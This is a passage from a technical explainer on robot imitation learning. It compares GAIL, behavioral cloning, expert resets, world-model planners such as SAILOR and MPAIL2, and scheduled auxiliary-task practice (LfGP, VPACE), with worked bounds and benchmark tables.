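| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 10,362 | 9,575 |

On every robot except Walker, GAIL's lead over cloning was larger with the smaller set of demonstrations. Feature matching kept up on Hopper but did worse than random actions on Ant, which fits Ho and Ermon's warning that the method fails if no weighted sum of the chosen features explains the expert's behaviour.

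On Reacher, a small simulated arm that moves its tip to a target, cloning needed less data than GAIL. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11.0 and GAIL scored −67.2, while the expert scored −4.1. An entropy bonus improved GAIL's score to −32.4. With 18 demonstrations, cloning scored −4.8 and the best version of GAIL scored −5.0.

The five-robot comparison put cloning at a disadvantage because each demonstration contained only about 50 state-action pairs. Kostrikov and colleagues explain that the procedure keeps only every 20th step to make imitation harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when trained on the full recordings. With four demonstrations, cloning had about 200 pairs and had to set aside 30% of them to decide when to stop training. GAIL could compensate for the missing steps with millions of steps of practice.

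The scores are also noisy. For these five robots, they appear to come from a single trained policy per setting. Cloning on Walker scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but 1,264 with 18, which is hard to explain except by chance in training.

The always-positive reward must have helped GAIL on robots whose attempts end with a fall, as the Hopper test with the fixed discriminator suggests. It can't explain the result on HalfCheetah, where all attempts have the same length, so a constant reward gives no guidance. GAIL's lead on HalfCheetah, 4,516 to −494, is better evidence that practice on a learned reward helped, at least when recordings are this sparse.

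### What a large comparison found

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis report that many recent papers still propose variations of GAIL. Such papers often change several details at once, so it is hard to tell which change improved the result. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 500,000 policies with it. They used ten simulated tasks, with 11 demonstrations per task, and kept only every 20th step of each demonstration. In most experiments, they drew the settings at random. They scored each run by its average return over all of training, so that fast learning counted too, and compared options by the score that the best 5% of each option's runs exceeded.

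In five of the tasks, attempts varied in length, and longer attempts usually showed better behaviour. On these tasks, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas, but the absorbing-state correction removed this advantage. Orsini and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier success came from the bias towards long attempts rather than from imitating the expert.

With the correction in place, the reward log D − log(1 − D) worked best on every task with demonstrations from a trained policy, while −log(1 − D) worked best with human demonstrations. The human data covered only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand. On the door task, the discriminator did better when it compared only the states, without the person's actions. Orsini and colleagues warn that methods tuned on artificial demonstrations may perform poorly with human ones.

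AIRL's specialised discriminator did not help imitation. Its log π(a|s) term, which lets the learned reward f remain informative after training, significantly hurt performance, and an ordinary network did at least as well as the specialised designs. An engineer who wants to keep the reward may therefore have to accept a worse policy during training.

Rescaling the inputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 often had a larger effect than changing the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The discriminator's learning rate also mattered, and the best value could be 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

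Ho and Ermon expected GAIL to learn much faster when it started from a cloned policy. Orsini and colleagues found very little gain on most tasks. The cloned policy usually got worse soon after GAIL training began, because the discriminator and the network that estimates future rewards still had random weights and changed the policy in arbitrary ways.

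## What the search for a policy costs

The linear bound on the performance gap helps only if training finds a policy that performs about as well as the expert under the learned reward. Reinforcement learning searches for this policy by trial and error, and in the worst case the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the horizon.

### A tree with one rewarded leaf

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves this with a tree-shaped task. Each attempt starts at the root, each action leads down a different branch, and branches never rejoin. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. Every candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else, so an attempt that ends at any other leaf earns nothing and doesn't show which of the remaining leaves has the reward. With two actions and a horizon of 20, the tree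 has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths, and the learner may have to try nearly all of them. With |A| actions and a horizon of H, the learner needs on the order of |A|^H interactions, even to earn just over half of the highest possible return.

Behavioral cloning would solve this task after one demonstration, because the demonstration shows the right action in every state on the expert's path. The standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms use the same demonstration only to choose the reward, not to guide the search for a policy.

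Expert resets shorten the search by starting training attempts from states in a demonstration. Suppose the rewarded leaf is the one the expert reaches. The learner starts in the expert's last state before the leaf, tries both actions and keeps the one that earns the reward. It then starts one step earlier, tries both actions there and finishes each attempt with the action it has already learned. Working back to the root takes 2 × 20 = 40 attempts. Each attempt runs to a leaf, so the total is 420 steps of practice, compared with about 21 million for trying every path.

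The learned reward may also be wrong during training. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a tree in which the learned reward is 1 at the expert's leaf and also 1 at a leaf the expert never visits. A learner that starts at the root may have to search much of the tree to find either, and the spurious reward can move in the next round. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Ren, Swamy and colleagues argue that looking for the best policy under such a reward is wasted effort, because the expert need not be optimal under it. The learner only has to do as well as the expert on average under the rewards chosen during training. In the first 100,000 steps of practice on simulated robots, Ren and colleagues saw the gap between the learner and the expert repeatedly widen again as a GAIL-like method's rewards came to reflect new differences between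 them.

### Starting from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues turned the backward search into an algorithm, Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP), which trains a separate policy for each step, starting with the last.

1. The simulator places the learner in a state that the expert reached at step t.
2. The learner takes a random action, and the policies already trained for the later steps finish the attempt.
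3. After many such attempts, the algorithm picks the policy for step t that keeps the largest gap to the expert, over all candidate rewards, as small as possible.
4. The algorithm moves to step t − 1 and repeats the procedure.

Each step needs practice on the order of H³|A|²/ε², times the logarithm of the number of candidate policies and rewards. Here ε is the gap that training leaves at that step, divided by H. This is still a large amount of practice, but it is no longer exponential. A variant trains one policy for all steps by choosing the starting step at random.

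Expert resets can bring back the quadratic loss. If the errors ε average ε̄, the performance gap can be as large as ε̄H², and Swamy and colleagues prove that this bound is tight. Suppose that H is 100 and that a policy takes a wrong first action in 10% of attempts and can never recover. Training attempts start at random steps, so only one in 100 starts at the first step, and the average training error is only about 0.001. When the policy is run from the first step, it loses about 10 steps of reward per attempt on average.

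Even so, MMDP can avoid mistakes that a clone cannot, because it observes what the later policies do. In one example, a learner moves along three rows and earns reward in the top two. The expert always stays in the middle row. The policy for step 2 wrongly moves down with probability Hε, and all later policies go straight. A clone copies the expert and stays in the middle at step 1, so it loses an average of εH(H − 1) steps of reward, or 9.9 when ε is 0.001 and H is 100. MMDP learns to move up first, so a slip at step 2 only returns it to the middle row and it loses no reward.

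A third algorithm, FILTER, is designed to limit the quadratic loss. It starts each attempt from an expert state with probability α and from the ordinary starting state otherwise. Its performance gap is at most the smaller of ε̄H² and ε_r H, where ε_r is the per-step reward gap from ordinary starting states. But good results on this mix of starting states don't guarantee that either error is small, and Swamy and colleagues could not prove a stronger result.

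They tested FILTER on five simulated tasks. In the three walking and running tasks, the learner had 25 demonstrations. The simulator sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one in these tasks, because cloning would otherwise have matched the expert. FILTER found good policies faster than the same method without resets on four of the five tasks. An α of 0.5 worked best for walking and running, while an α of 1 worked best for a four-legged robot in a large maze, where reaching the goal by chance is much harder. Ren and colleagues later disclosed that the strongest maze results also relied on mixing expert data into training. In their comparison, FILTER without this addition earned no reward in the maze.

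Most simulators can start from any recorded state. But Swamy and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this in the real world, and Ren and colleagues call it unrealistic for household robots. A reset has to reproduce the whole state, including velocities and the positions of objects. For block stacking, a person could probably return the arm to a recorded pose above the tray and put the blocks back, since everything in that state is at rest. Recreating the moment when a block slides out of the gripper would be much harder.

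### Mixing expert data into practice

Ren and colleagues wanted to use the expert's states without placing the robot in them. Their general result covers any policy search that keeps up with the expert on average. If π̄ picks at random among the policies from all rounds of training, then

J(π*) − J(π̄) ≤ average gap under the chosen rewards + H · average regret of the reward choice.

The regret measures how much better the opponent would have done with the best single reward in hindsight. Like the linear bound, this result requires the true reward to be among the candidates.

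Their first algorithm, HyPE, fits its action-value function to a mixture of the learner's attempts and the demonstrations, so the learner gets examples of good states before it can reach them itself. Under strong assumptions about the task and the value function, the policy search contributes a loss of order H²/√M after M rounds, where H is the horizon. For this loss to grow only linearly with the horizon, the number of rounds must quadruple each time the horizon doubles.

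HyPER, the second algorithm, trains a model of the environment on the same kind of mixture and performs expert resets inside the model, so the real robot only has to run the current policy to collect data. HyPER's guarantee contains the term 2√ε_M · H², where ε_M is the error from learning the model. At a horizon of 100, an error of 0.0001 makes this term 200, the largest possible gap in total reward when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The guarantee is informative only for extremely accurate models, so the evidence for HyPER comes more from experiments.

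On simulated walking and running robots with 64 demonstrations, HyPER trained for 150,000 steps and the other interactive methods for a million. HyPE and HyPER both reached the expert's level faster than the alternatives, especially on the harder robots. In the large maze, HyPE made progress but scored below cloning unless it also used resets in the real environment. HyPER overtook cloning without resets, and it matched cloning's score with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE needed with resets.

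A simpler version adds the expert's transitions to the learner's replay buffer, and the learner trains on them as if they were its own. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) also uses the expert's next action to estimate the value of expert states. In tests in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learners with only the replay-buffer change took 140 to 299 rounds to reach 90% of the expert's performance on four simulated robots. At 5,000 steps per round, that is still 0.7 to 1.5 million steps of practice.

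### When the learner cannot copy the expert

These guarantees assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when it cannot. A human expert may see things that a robot learner's cameras miss, or have joints that the robot lacks. Even two robots of the same model may not be able to move identically because of wear and manufacturing differences.

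They begin with a lower bound that Jia and colleagues had proved. For any horizon H and any number C up to 2^H, there are a set of C policies, an expert outside that set and a family of two-action tasks for which any algorithm needs on the order of C queries to return a policy within 1/4 of the best. The queries can go to the expert or to a simulator that can start in any state. The expert answers each query with the value of an action, which is more than a demonstration provides. With C at 2²⁰, the search again takes about a million queries. In the worst case, then, the search is long even with resets and an expert who reports action values.

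Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs few demonstrations under misspecification, so a lack of demonstrations doesn't cause this difficulty. But the algorithm has to compare every pair of candidate policies. A million candidates form about 500 billion pairs, and a neural network can represent far more than a million policies.

An efficient search therefore needs some further condition on the task. The one they propose, *reward-agnostic policy completeness*, requires the learner to be able to improve its policy nearly as much as the best possible actions would, even if it can't copy the expert. The definition uses the advantage A_r^π(s, a), which is the extra return under reward r from taking action a in state s instead of following π there, with π in control afterwards. For a given policy and reward, the error is

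ε_Π(π, r) = E[ max over a of A_r^π(s, a) ] − max over π′ in Π of E[ A_r^π(s, π′(s)) ],

where both averages run over the expert's states. The first average picks the best action separately in every state. The second is the most that a single policy in the learner's class Π can achieve. The completeness error ε_Π is the largest value of this difference for any π in Π and any candidate reward, and it lies between 0 and H.

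Suppose a robot has to grasp a long block, but its camera doesn't show which way the block points. If the gripper must line up with the block at one step out of 100, the best available policy may guess wrong in half its attempts and lose the whole return of 40 each time. This contributes 0.5 × 40/100 = 0.2 to the error. If the gripper can hold the block from any direction, the missing information adds nothing to the error, even though the learner still can't copy the expert's choice of angle.

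With unlimited demonstrations, the bound after n rounds of choosing a reward and searching for a policy is

J(π*) − J(π̄) ≤ Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln|R|/n),

where R is the set of candidate rewards.

The term Hε_Π is the loss from misspecification, and practice does not reduce it. For the hidden block it is 100 × 0.2 = 20, which is half of the return, as one would expect from guessing wrong half the time. The term grows linearly with the horizon H if ε_Π stays constant, but quadratically if ε_Π grows in proportion to H.

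The H²ε term comes from the policy search, which leaves an error ε at each step. It has the same form as the quadratic bound for cloning. With ε at 0.001, the term is 10 for a horizon of 100 and 40 for a horizon of 200. The policy search can therefore bring back quadratic growth, even though the learner practises in the environment. Shrinking ε in proportion to 1/H restores linear growth but requires more practice. Under the guarantee for MMDP, the total practice over all steps is at most of order H⁴/ε², so doubling the horizon and halving ε multiplies this limit by 64. Actual tasks may need far less.

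The last term, H√(ln|R|/n), is the error from having to search for the right rewards to train against, and it shrinks with more rounds. With a million candidate rewards and a horizon of 100, it is about 12 after 1,000 rounds and 1.2 after 100,000, ignoring constants.

The analysis does not account for how well the learner recovers from its own mistakes, because the completeness error averages over the expert's states, a limitation Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge.

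Resetting the robot to the expert's states can also be unhelpful if it can't follow the expert from there. The GUITAR algorithm can instead take starting states from other recordings, such as those of a less skilled policy that the robot can follow. It still learns the reward only from the expert, so the weaker behaviour doesn't become the goal.

Experiments in simulated mazes and on walking robots tested this. In one maze, an obstacle blocked the expert's route for the learner. GUITAR, which started from states along a route that was still open, was the only interactive method that solved the task. In another maze, a safety rule kept the learner out of the lower half, and resetting only to expert states in the first corridor sped up learning. When the learner's limbs differed in length from the expert's, the expert's states were physically impossible for the learner, but resetting to states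 from a policy with the learner's own body helped.

The choice of states mattered even without misspecification. In the large maze, resets to states from the expert's short routes worked about as well as resets to all expert states, while resets to states from the long routes failed. The short routes covered the area near the goals more densely. None of these experiments involved handling objects. GUITAR's advantage in the blocked maze also depended on recordings of a policy that could already follow the open route.

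### Searching for corrections to a cloned policy

A reasonably good clone spends much of its time near the expert's path, so a search can start from the clone and look for corrections. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* for simulated robot arms with two cameras. Their system, SAILOR, combines a cloned diffusion policy with a world model, which predicts how a compressed description z of the scene will change after each action. A reward model scores how closely a predicted scene resembles the expert's data, and a critic V estimates the reward beyond the end of the prediction.

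At each step, SAILOR chooses an action as follows.

1. The cloned policy proposes the next eight actions.
2. A planner adds random corrections to them and produces 256 alternative plans.
3. The world model predicts the outcome of each plan, which receives the score Σ γʰ r(z_{t+h}) + γᵏ V(z_{t+k}), where r is the learned reward, h runs from 0 to k − 1 and k is the length of the plan.
4. The planner shifts its corrections towards the best-scoring plans and samples again, for six rounds in total.
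5. The arm carries out only the first action of the resulting plan. The search then starts again from the new camera images.

Training begins with the cloned policy acting alone for about 20% of the practice budget. From these attempts, the world model and the reward model learn which mistakes the clone makes. SAILOR then controls the arm and keeps updating its models on both its own attempts and the demonstrations. Periodically, it relabels recent states with the actions its planner would choose and trains the cloned policy on these labels. This resembles DAgger with the planner in place of the human expert.

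The table shows six of the 12 manipulation tasks that Jain and colleagues used, with the number of demonstrations in the smallest and largest training sets. The last column is the practice budget divided by the horizon.

| Task | Horizon | Demonstrations | Practice steps | Equivalent full-length attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 100 | 5–15 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Open a door | 200 | 1–5 | 100,000 | 500 |
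| Stack two blocks | 150 | 15–25 | 300,000 | 2,000 |
| Push a cube with a tool | 100 | 5–15 | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| Fit a square tool into a slot | 200 | 50–100 | 500,000 | 2,500 |
| Sort bread and a can into bins | 400 | 50–100 | 500,000 | 1,250 |

They measured success over 50 attempts for each of three training runs. SAILOR had a higher success rate than the cloned diffusion policy on all 12 tasks and with every number of demonstrations, and its lead was particularly large when demonstrations were few. On three tasks they gave the clone up to 200 demonstrations, but its success rate levelled off after about 100 and stayed below SAILOR's. More demonstrations of successful attempts were evidently a poor substitute for practice. The comparison doesn't account for the time that practice takes, and cloning needs no practice. At 20 steps per second, 500,000 steps would keep a real arm moving for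 almost seven hours, not counting the time needed to put objects back.

In a second comparison, Jain and colleagues tested whether the world model was useful by training the same kind of diffusion policy without one, directly by reinforcement learning on a learned reward. Even with five times as much practice, this policy didn't reach SAILOR's success rate. On the tasks they examined, SAILOR also performed worse when they removed the cloned policy's initial attempts, the expert data from the world model's training, or the retraining of the cloned policy.

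To test whether SAILOR corrected mistakes, the researchers let the clone run until it failed, for instance by narrowly missing a hook with a tool. They then reset the simulator to a moment when success was still possible and let SAILOR take over. SAILOR completed the task in the examples shown, and the learned reward distinguished its attempts from the clone's failures. Searching eight times as many plans as in training didn't lower the success rate, so a more thorough search did not exploit errors in the learned reward on the tasks tested. SAILOR's corrections stay close to the clone's proposals, which probably helps prevent such exploitation but also suggests that SAILOR would struggle with a clone that never gets near the goal.

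### Work from 2026

Several newer methods also improve a cloned policy, but in other ways. *XPACE* (2026) uses a world model to generate trajectories that leave a demonstration and return to it, filters them, and fine-tunes the clone on the recoveries and the expert's data. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) trains a second policy to correct the clone's actions, with rewards from a discriminator. A world model's errors also compound, because each prediction builds on the previous one. *Q-Learning With World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the policy and its value function only on real transitions and uses imagined ones only to choose among actions.

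*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) applied planning under a learned reward to real robot arms. The system, MPAIL2, learns its reward, world model, critic and policy during practice rather than starting from a cloned policy. Its demonstrations don't include the expert's actions. As in SAILOR, a planner compares imagined plans before each action. MPAIL2 learned to pick up and place an object in less than 40 minutes, including resets and computation.

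The table gives average success rates over three training runs. For the methods that practise, "best" means the most successful saved version, which the researchers identified afterwards.

| Task | MPAIL2, best | MPAIL2, final | Without the planner, best | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 100% | 62% | 64% | 94% |
| Pick and place | 82% | 68% | 16% | 12% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 4% | 34% |

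A version of DAC, which has neither a world model nor a planner, never succeeded on the real arms, and neither did a reinforcement learning method that had the demonstrations, the expert's actions and a hand-designed reward. The pick-and-place result is strong evidence that a world model and a planner can make the search practical on a physical robot. But the final versions of MPAIL2 were less reliable. They ended well below cloning on block pushing and almost level with it on the mug task. Choosing the best version required success labels, which a robot learning only from a learned reward would not have.

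## How a robot settles for part of the task

A robot can also stop improving once it has learned to complete only part of the task. Ablett and colleagues saw this in the block-stacking task, where an arm trained by adversarial imitation learned to hover over the green block without picking up the blue one. They attribute this to a *deceptive reward*, in which the easiest ways to increase reward lead the learner away from the behaviour with the highest return. Hovering is then a local maximum, because small changes to the policy lower the return even though a very different policy would raise it.

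### A stacking task with six states

To explain the mechanism, Ablett and colleagues simplify stacking to a model with six states and five moves per attempt. The expert reaches the blue block, grasps it, lifts it, moves it over the green block and stays there for the last move. From some states the robot can drop the block and then has to return to the start. A shortcut leads from the start to the position over the green block, with the gripper empty. The model uses the same state for hovering over the green block whether or not the robot has brought the blue one.

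The learner trains on the output of a perfect discriminator instead of the true reward, which it never observes. The discriminator gives +1 to every state-action pair in the demonstration and −1 to every other pair.

| Move | In the demonstration | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, grasp or lift the blue block | Yes | +1 | 0 |
| Carry it over the green block | Yes | +1 | 0 |
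| Stay over the green block | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| Take the shortcut | No | −1 | −5 |
| Drop the block | No | −1 | 0 |
| Return to the start after a drop | No | −1 | 0 |

The next table adds up these rewards for the expert's attempt and for the learner's first three episodes.

| Attempt | Moves | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Reach, grasp, lift, carry, stay | 5 | 1 |
| Episode 1 | Shortcut, then stay four times | 3 | −1 |
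| Episode 2 | Reach, drop, return, shortcut, stay | −1 | −4 |
| Episode 3 | Reach, grasp, drop, return, shortcut | −1 | −5 |

The learner stores an action value Q for each move, starting at 0. After every episode it goes through all the recorded moves repeatedly until the values settle. With no discounting, each update has the form

Q ← Q + 0.1 · (r + Q_next − Q),

where r is the learned reward and Q_next is the value of what comes next, or 0 after the last move.

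After episode 1, the shortcut has a value of 2.7, although its rewards sum to 3. Each pass through the data ends with the final move, which earned only 1 and had no moves after it. This lowers the value of staying from 4 to 3.7, and the shortcut itself subtracts 1. In the next two episodes, the learner sets off towards the blue block, drops it, and then takes the shortcut too late to gain much from hovering. At the start state, the shortcut now has a value of 0.49, and reaching for the blue block has a value of 0.13. A policy that follows the higher value takes the shortcut again and gets a true return of −1.

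These values depend on how the update defines Q_next. Ablett and colleagues' formula uses the highest action value in the next state. Applied literally to the three episodes, it makes grasping worth 1, because the untried lift still has a value of 0, and reaching worth 2, so the learner would go for the blue block. The published 0.49 and 0.13 result if Q_next is instead the value of the move the learner actually made next. The learner therefore gets trapped only if its value estimates reflect its own failed grasps. In such a small task, a few more random attempts would probably complete the expert's route anyway, but a robot arm is much less likely to grasp and stack a block by chance.

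### Telling a failed search from a wrong reward

The learned reward in this example ranks the two behaviours correctly, since the expert earns 5 and the shortcut earns 3. The learner still fails to find the better behaviour, and the reward makes this more likely by adding points for hovering and subtracting them for every dropped block. The linear bound on the performance gap still holds, but it guarantees little here because the learner trails the expert by 0.4 per step under the learned reward.

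The comparison suggests a test for a robot that gets a high return under the learned reward but still fails the task. An engineer can score the robot's attempts and the expert's with the same saved copy of that reward.

- If the expert scores higher, the reward has a better policy to offer and the search has missed it. More exploration could help.
- If the robot scores higher while failing the task, the reward itself is wrong. A more thorough search would then probably make the robot better at the wrong behaviour.

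In adversarial methods, the discriminator learns to score the expert's data above the learner's, so a higher score for the expert on the training demonstrations is weak evidence in this test. The comparison is fairer with demonstrations the discriminator has never seen, and all attempts should have the same length. Even then, a higher score for the expert doesn't rule out an undiscovered policy that outscores the expert but fails the task.

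Expert resets, which start the robot from states in the expert's demonstrations, can also help test whether the learned reward is at fault. If the robot learns to finish the stack when it starts with the blue block already in the gripper, the reward is good enough for that part of the task, and the difficulty is in reaching that state. If a robot that can already stack stops stacking during further training while its return under the learned reward rises, the reward is at fault.

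### Four tasks with a simulated arm

Ablett and colleagues ran their experiments on a simulated Franka Emika Panda arm with two 4-centimetre blocks in a tray. Each attempt lasts 360 steps, or 18 seconds. The policy receives 59 numbers, including the exact position and velocity of each block, rather than camera images. A success must last half a second to count, so a block that slides off immediately isn't treated as stacked.

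Learning from Guided Play (LfGP) practises simpler tasks, such as reaching and lifting, as well as the main task, and has separate demonstrations for them. Its developers compared it with cloning and with Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), the adversarial method that reuses old attempts. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the single-task methods the same total number of state-action pairs as LfGP, all from the main task.

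| Task | Goal | Expert pairs for each method | Practice steps for DAC and LfGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | Put the blue block on the green one | 6,000 | 2 million |
| Unstack-Stack | Take the green block off the blue one, then stack blue on green | 6,000 | 2 million |
| Bring | Move the blue block into a marked zone | 6,000 | 2 million |
| Insert | Fit the blue block into a slot 1 millimetre wider than the block | 7,000 | 4 million |

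They trained every method with five random seeds. Every 100,000 steps, they froze the policies and measured the success rate over 50 attempts from random starting positions. LfGP matched the expert's success rate on Stack, Unstack-Stack and Insert, where the other methods did significantly worse. On Bring, LfGP ended slightly below the expert and level with single-task cloning. DAC performed very poorly on all four tasks, and cloning outperformed it with the same amount of expert data.

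This result contradicts the earlier comparisons in which adversarial imitation beat cloning, and part of the difference is explained by how long the clone was trained. Ho and Ermon stopped its training early, whereas Ablett and colleagues trained it for as many updates as the other methods. When Ablett and colleagues tried early stopping on the stacking task, the clone did much worse. Some of GAIL's reported lead on walking robots may therefore come from clones that stopped training too soon.

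The researchers saved DAC's policy at four points between 200,000 and 800,000 steps and ran each version from the same starting position to see what it had learned. The arm settled on moving to the green block and hovering nearby, and never learned to reach the blue block, let alone grasp it. DAC's value function gave high values to positions above the green block. After 200,000 steps LfGP could already reach and push the blue block, and after 600,000 it could grasp the block and almost stack it.

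A bias towards long or short attempts can't explain the hovering, because every attempt ran for 360 steps. Adversarial imitation can work for some manipulation tasks. DAC had succeeded on Kostrikov and colleagues' simulated Kuka arm, although neither of the arm's tasks required it to grasp and release an object. In Ablett and colleagues' experiments, DAC's return on Insert eventually began to rise under a hand-written reward, but its success rate didn't rise to a comparable degree. They say it is unclear whether DAC would level off with longer training.

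### Why retraining the discriminator may not free the robot

The six-state example uses a fixed learned reward, whereas adversarial imitation keeps retraining the discriminator. With an ideal discriminator, the reward for a state-action pair is the logarithm of the expert's visit frequency divided by the learner's. The expert spends one move in five staying over the green block, and the shortcut policy spends four in five. The reward for staying would be log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.4, so staying would no longer be worthwhile.

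The same is true if the discriminator trains on all three episodes together. Five of their 15 moves stay over the green block, which gives staying there a reward of log 0.6, or about −0.5. Reaching for the blue block earns log 1.5, about 0.4, and grasping it earns log 3, about 1.1. These rewards favour the expert's route, so an ideal discriminator should eventually get the arm to stop hovering. But the simulated arm kept hovering. The explanations below are inferred from how the method works, since Ablett and colleagues did not test them separately.

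DAC's replay buffer can delay the correction, because in these experiments it was large enough to keep every attempt. Suppose the expert spends 20% of its time in some position, the hovering policy spends 80%, and earlier attempts never visited it. The reward for the position stays positive until hovering attempts make up a quarter of the buffer. After 400,000 steps of other behaviour, the arm could hover for about 133,000 steps before the reward turned negative. This delay is long, but it should end well before 2 million steps.

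In the six-state example, hovering with the blue block and hovering without it are the same state. The robot arm's state includes the block's position, so a perfect classifier could tell the two apart, but an imperfect one could still confuse them. A neural network has to learn the distinction from limited data, and training penalises abrupt changes in its output, so similar states tend to get similar scores. An arm hovering without the block matches a successful one in its gripper position and lack of movement.

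The training data may have made the resemblance more important. Hoping to bias the reward towards finishing the task, Ablett and colleagues added extra final states from successful attempts, each paired with an action of zero. These made up 95% of the expert examples shown to the discriminator. At the end of a successful stack, the gripper is open and close to the green block. However, DAC also did poorly without the extra states, so they cannot be the main cause.

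Correctly lowering the reward for hovering doesn't teach the arm to grasp. The policy shifts towards the alternative with the highest estimated value, which won't be grasping if most of the arm's own grasps have failed. The arm may hover somewhere else until the reward for that position falls too. DAC's value function had examples of successful grasps because its training data included expert transitions, which at first made up 10% of the total. This was not enough here, although mixing in expert data had helped Ren and colleagues' walking robots learn faster.

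GAIL trains only on fresh attempts, so it avoids the delay caused by replay data. Ablett and colleagues ran it on the stacking task to check that DAC was a fair baseline. But GAIL usually needs far more practice than DAC, so a run of this length can't show whether fresh data would eventually stop the arm from settling for part of the task.

### Practising the parts of the task

LfGP makes the arm practise movements it would otherwise avoid. For stacking, the extra tasks are opening the gripper, closing it, reaching the blue block, lifting it and moving it around. Insert also uses Bring as an extra task. Each task has its own demonstrations, discriminator, value function and policy.

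1. An attempt consists of eight periods of 45 steps. At the start of each period, a scheduler chooses a task, and that task's policy controls the arm.
2. All the recorded steps go into one shared buffer, whichever policy produced them.
3. Each discriminator learns to separate its own task's demonstrations from the steps in the buffer.
4. Every policy and value function trains on the shared data, with the rewards from its own discriminator. The stacking policy can therefore learn from a grasp that the lifting policy made.
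5. After training, engineers discard the scheduler and use only the policy for the main task.

The scheduler chooses tasks at random, with a preference for the main one. In half of the attempts it follows a hand-written sequence instead, such as reach, lift, stack and open the gripper, repeated once.

In the six-state example, one extra task is enough. Its demonstrations contain reaching, grasping and lifting but no hovering. Its discriminator therefore gives −1 for staying over the green block, so its policy gains nothing from the shortcut. Once that policy has lifted the block, the main policy only has to carry it across. The complete route then enters the shared buffer with a learned return of 5, and the main task's value function can learn to value it above the shortcut.

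The result on the arm also supports the view that DAC failed because of poor exploration. LfGP's stacking policy still optimises a reward from a discriminator trained on stacking demonstrations, and with more varied practice it learned to stack. The evidence is indirect, because more varied practice also changes what the discriminator learns.

### Which parts mattered

Ablett and colleagues changed the parts of LfGP one at a time on the stacking task to find out which were necessary. One version had all the extra demonstrations and trained all the policies, but only the main policy controlled the arm. It did worse than every version with a scheduler, so the extra demonstrations and rewards were not enough by themselves, and the arm also had to carry out the simpler tasks. How the scheduler chose among these tasks mattered much less. Random choices worked slightly better than a learned scheduler,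 and removing the hand-written sequences made little difference.

LfGP took longer with half the demonstrations, or with only every 20th step of each, but it still learned to stack as well as the expert. It also still significantly outperformed the other methods when ordinary demonstration steps replaced the extra final states.

In the first demonstrations of gripper opening, one of the extra tasks, an expert opened an empty gripper while hovering near a block. An arm trained on these recordings could hold the blue block directly above the green one, switch to the gripper-opening task, and carry the block away before dropping it in the tray. This matched the recordings better than releasing the block in place, since none of them showed one block on top of another. Ablett and colleagues fixed the problem by starting each of these demonstrations with 45 steps of another task, so that the expert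 sometimes had a block to release.

Starting LfGP from cloned policies tended to lower its final performance, as did replacing the learned gripper tasks with hand-written policies or rewards. The value estimates tended to explode early in training, when the discriminators gave very different scores to expert data and the learner's own. Every penalty the researchers tried on large value estimates reduced the final success rate, so they had to slow down the updates to the value targets and penalise large network weights instead.

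Engineers can reuse most of the extra demonstrations. The single-task methods needed 25,000 expert pairs for the four tasks, while LfGP needed about 9,000 distinct pairs, not counting the gripper-opening data that differed between tasks. But LfGP needs much more computation and practice. Training a stacking policy to 2 million steps took about 32 hours with LfGP, 12 with DAC and 3 with cloning on the same type of graphics processor. At the arm's control rate, 2 million steps would take almost 28 hours of continuous movement.

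Someone has to choose suitable extra tasks for LfGP and record each one separately. Ablett and colleagues don't know how many tasks the method can handle. Their experts were policies trained with detailed hand-written rewards, so these experiments don't show how well LfGP learns from human demonstrations, which contain pauses and variations. The arm also had exact block positions, which a real robot would have to estimate from sensors.

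### Examples of a finished task

Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, kept the scheduled practice but dropped the demonstrations. Their method, VPACE, needs only examples of finished states, such as the blue block resting on the green one, for the main task and for the simpler tasks of reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing.

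The main version of VPACE gives a reward of 1 to the examples and −1 to all the states in the robot's own attempts, without training a discriminator. A value function estimates which actions lead towards the examples. Because the reward is fixed in advance, the method is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning but is not a standard case of it.

Scheduled practice caused a new problem. The various policies took the arm into many unusual states, and the value function greatly overestimated some of them. A finished state that lasts forever should have the highest possible value, but after 300,000 steps the value function was higher for some other states than for the finished examples. In these states the arm was holding both blocks at once or had almost inserted the wrong block, and the policy went there instead of to the goal. The error lies in the value estimates and not in the reward,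 although the behavior looks like that of the hovering arm.

VPACE corrects it with a penalty on values outside the possible range:

λ · E[ max(Q − Q_max, 0)² + max(Q_min − Q, 0)² ].

Q_max is the average estimated value of the finished examples, and Q_min is the lowest reward divided by 1 − γ. The weight λ is 10 in the main experiments, and values of 1 and 100 worked equally well. The penalty is zero for any estimate between Q_min and Q_max. For an estimate 3 above Q_max, it adds 10 × 3² = 90 to the loss for that state and action.

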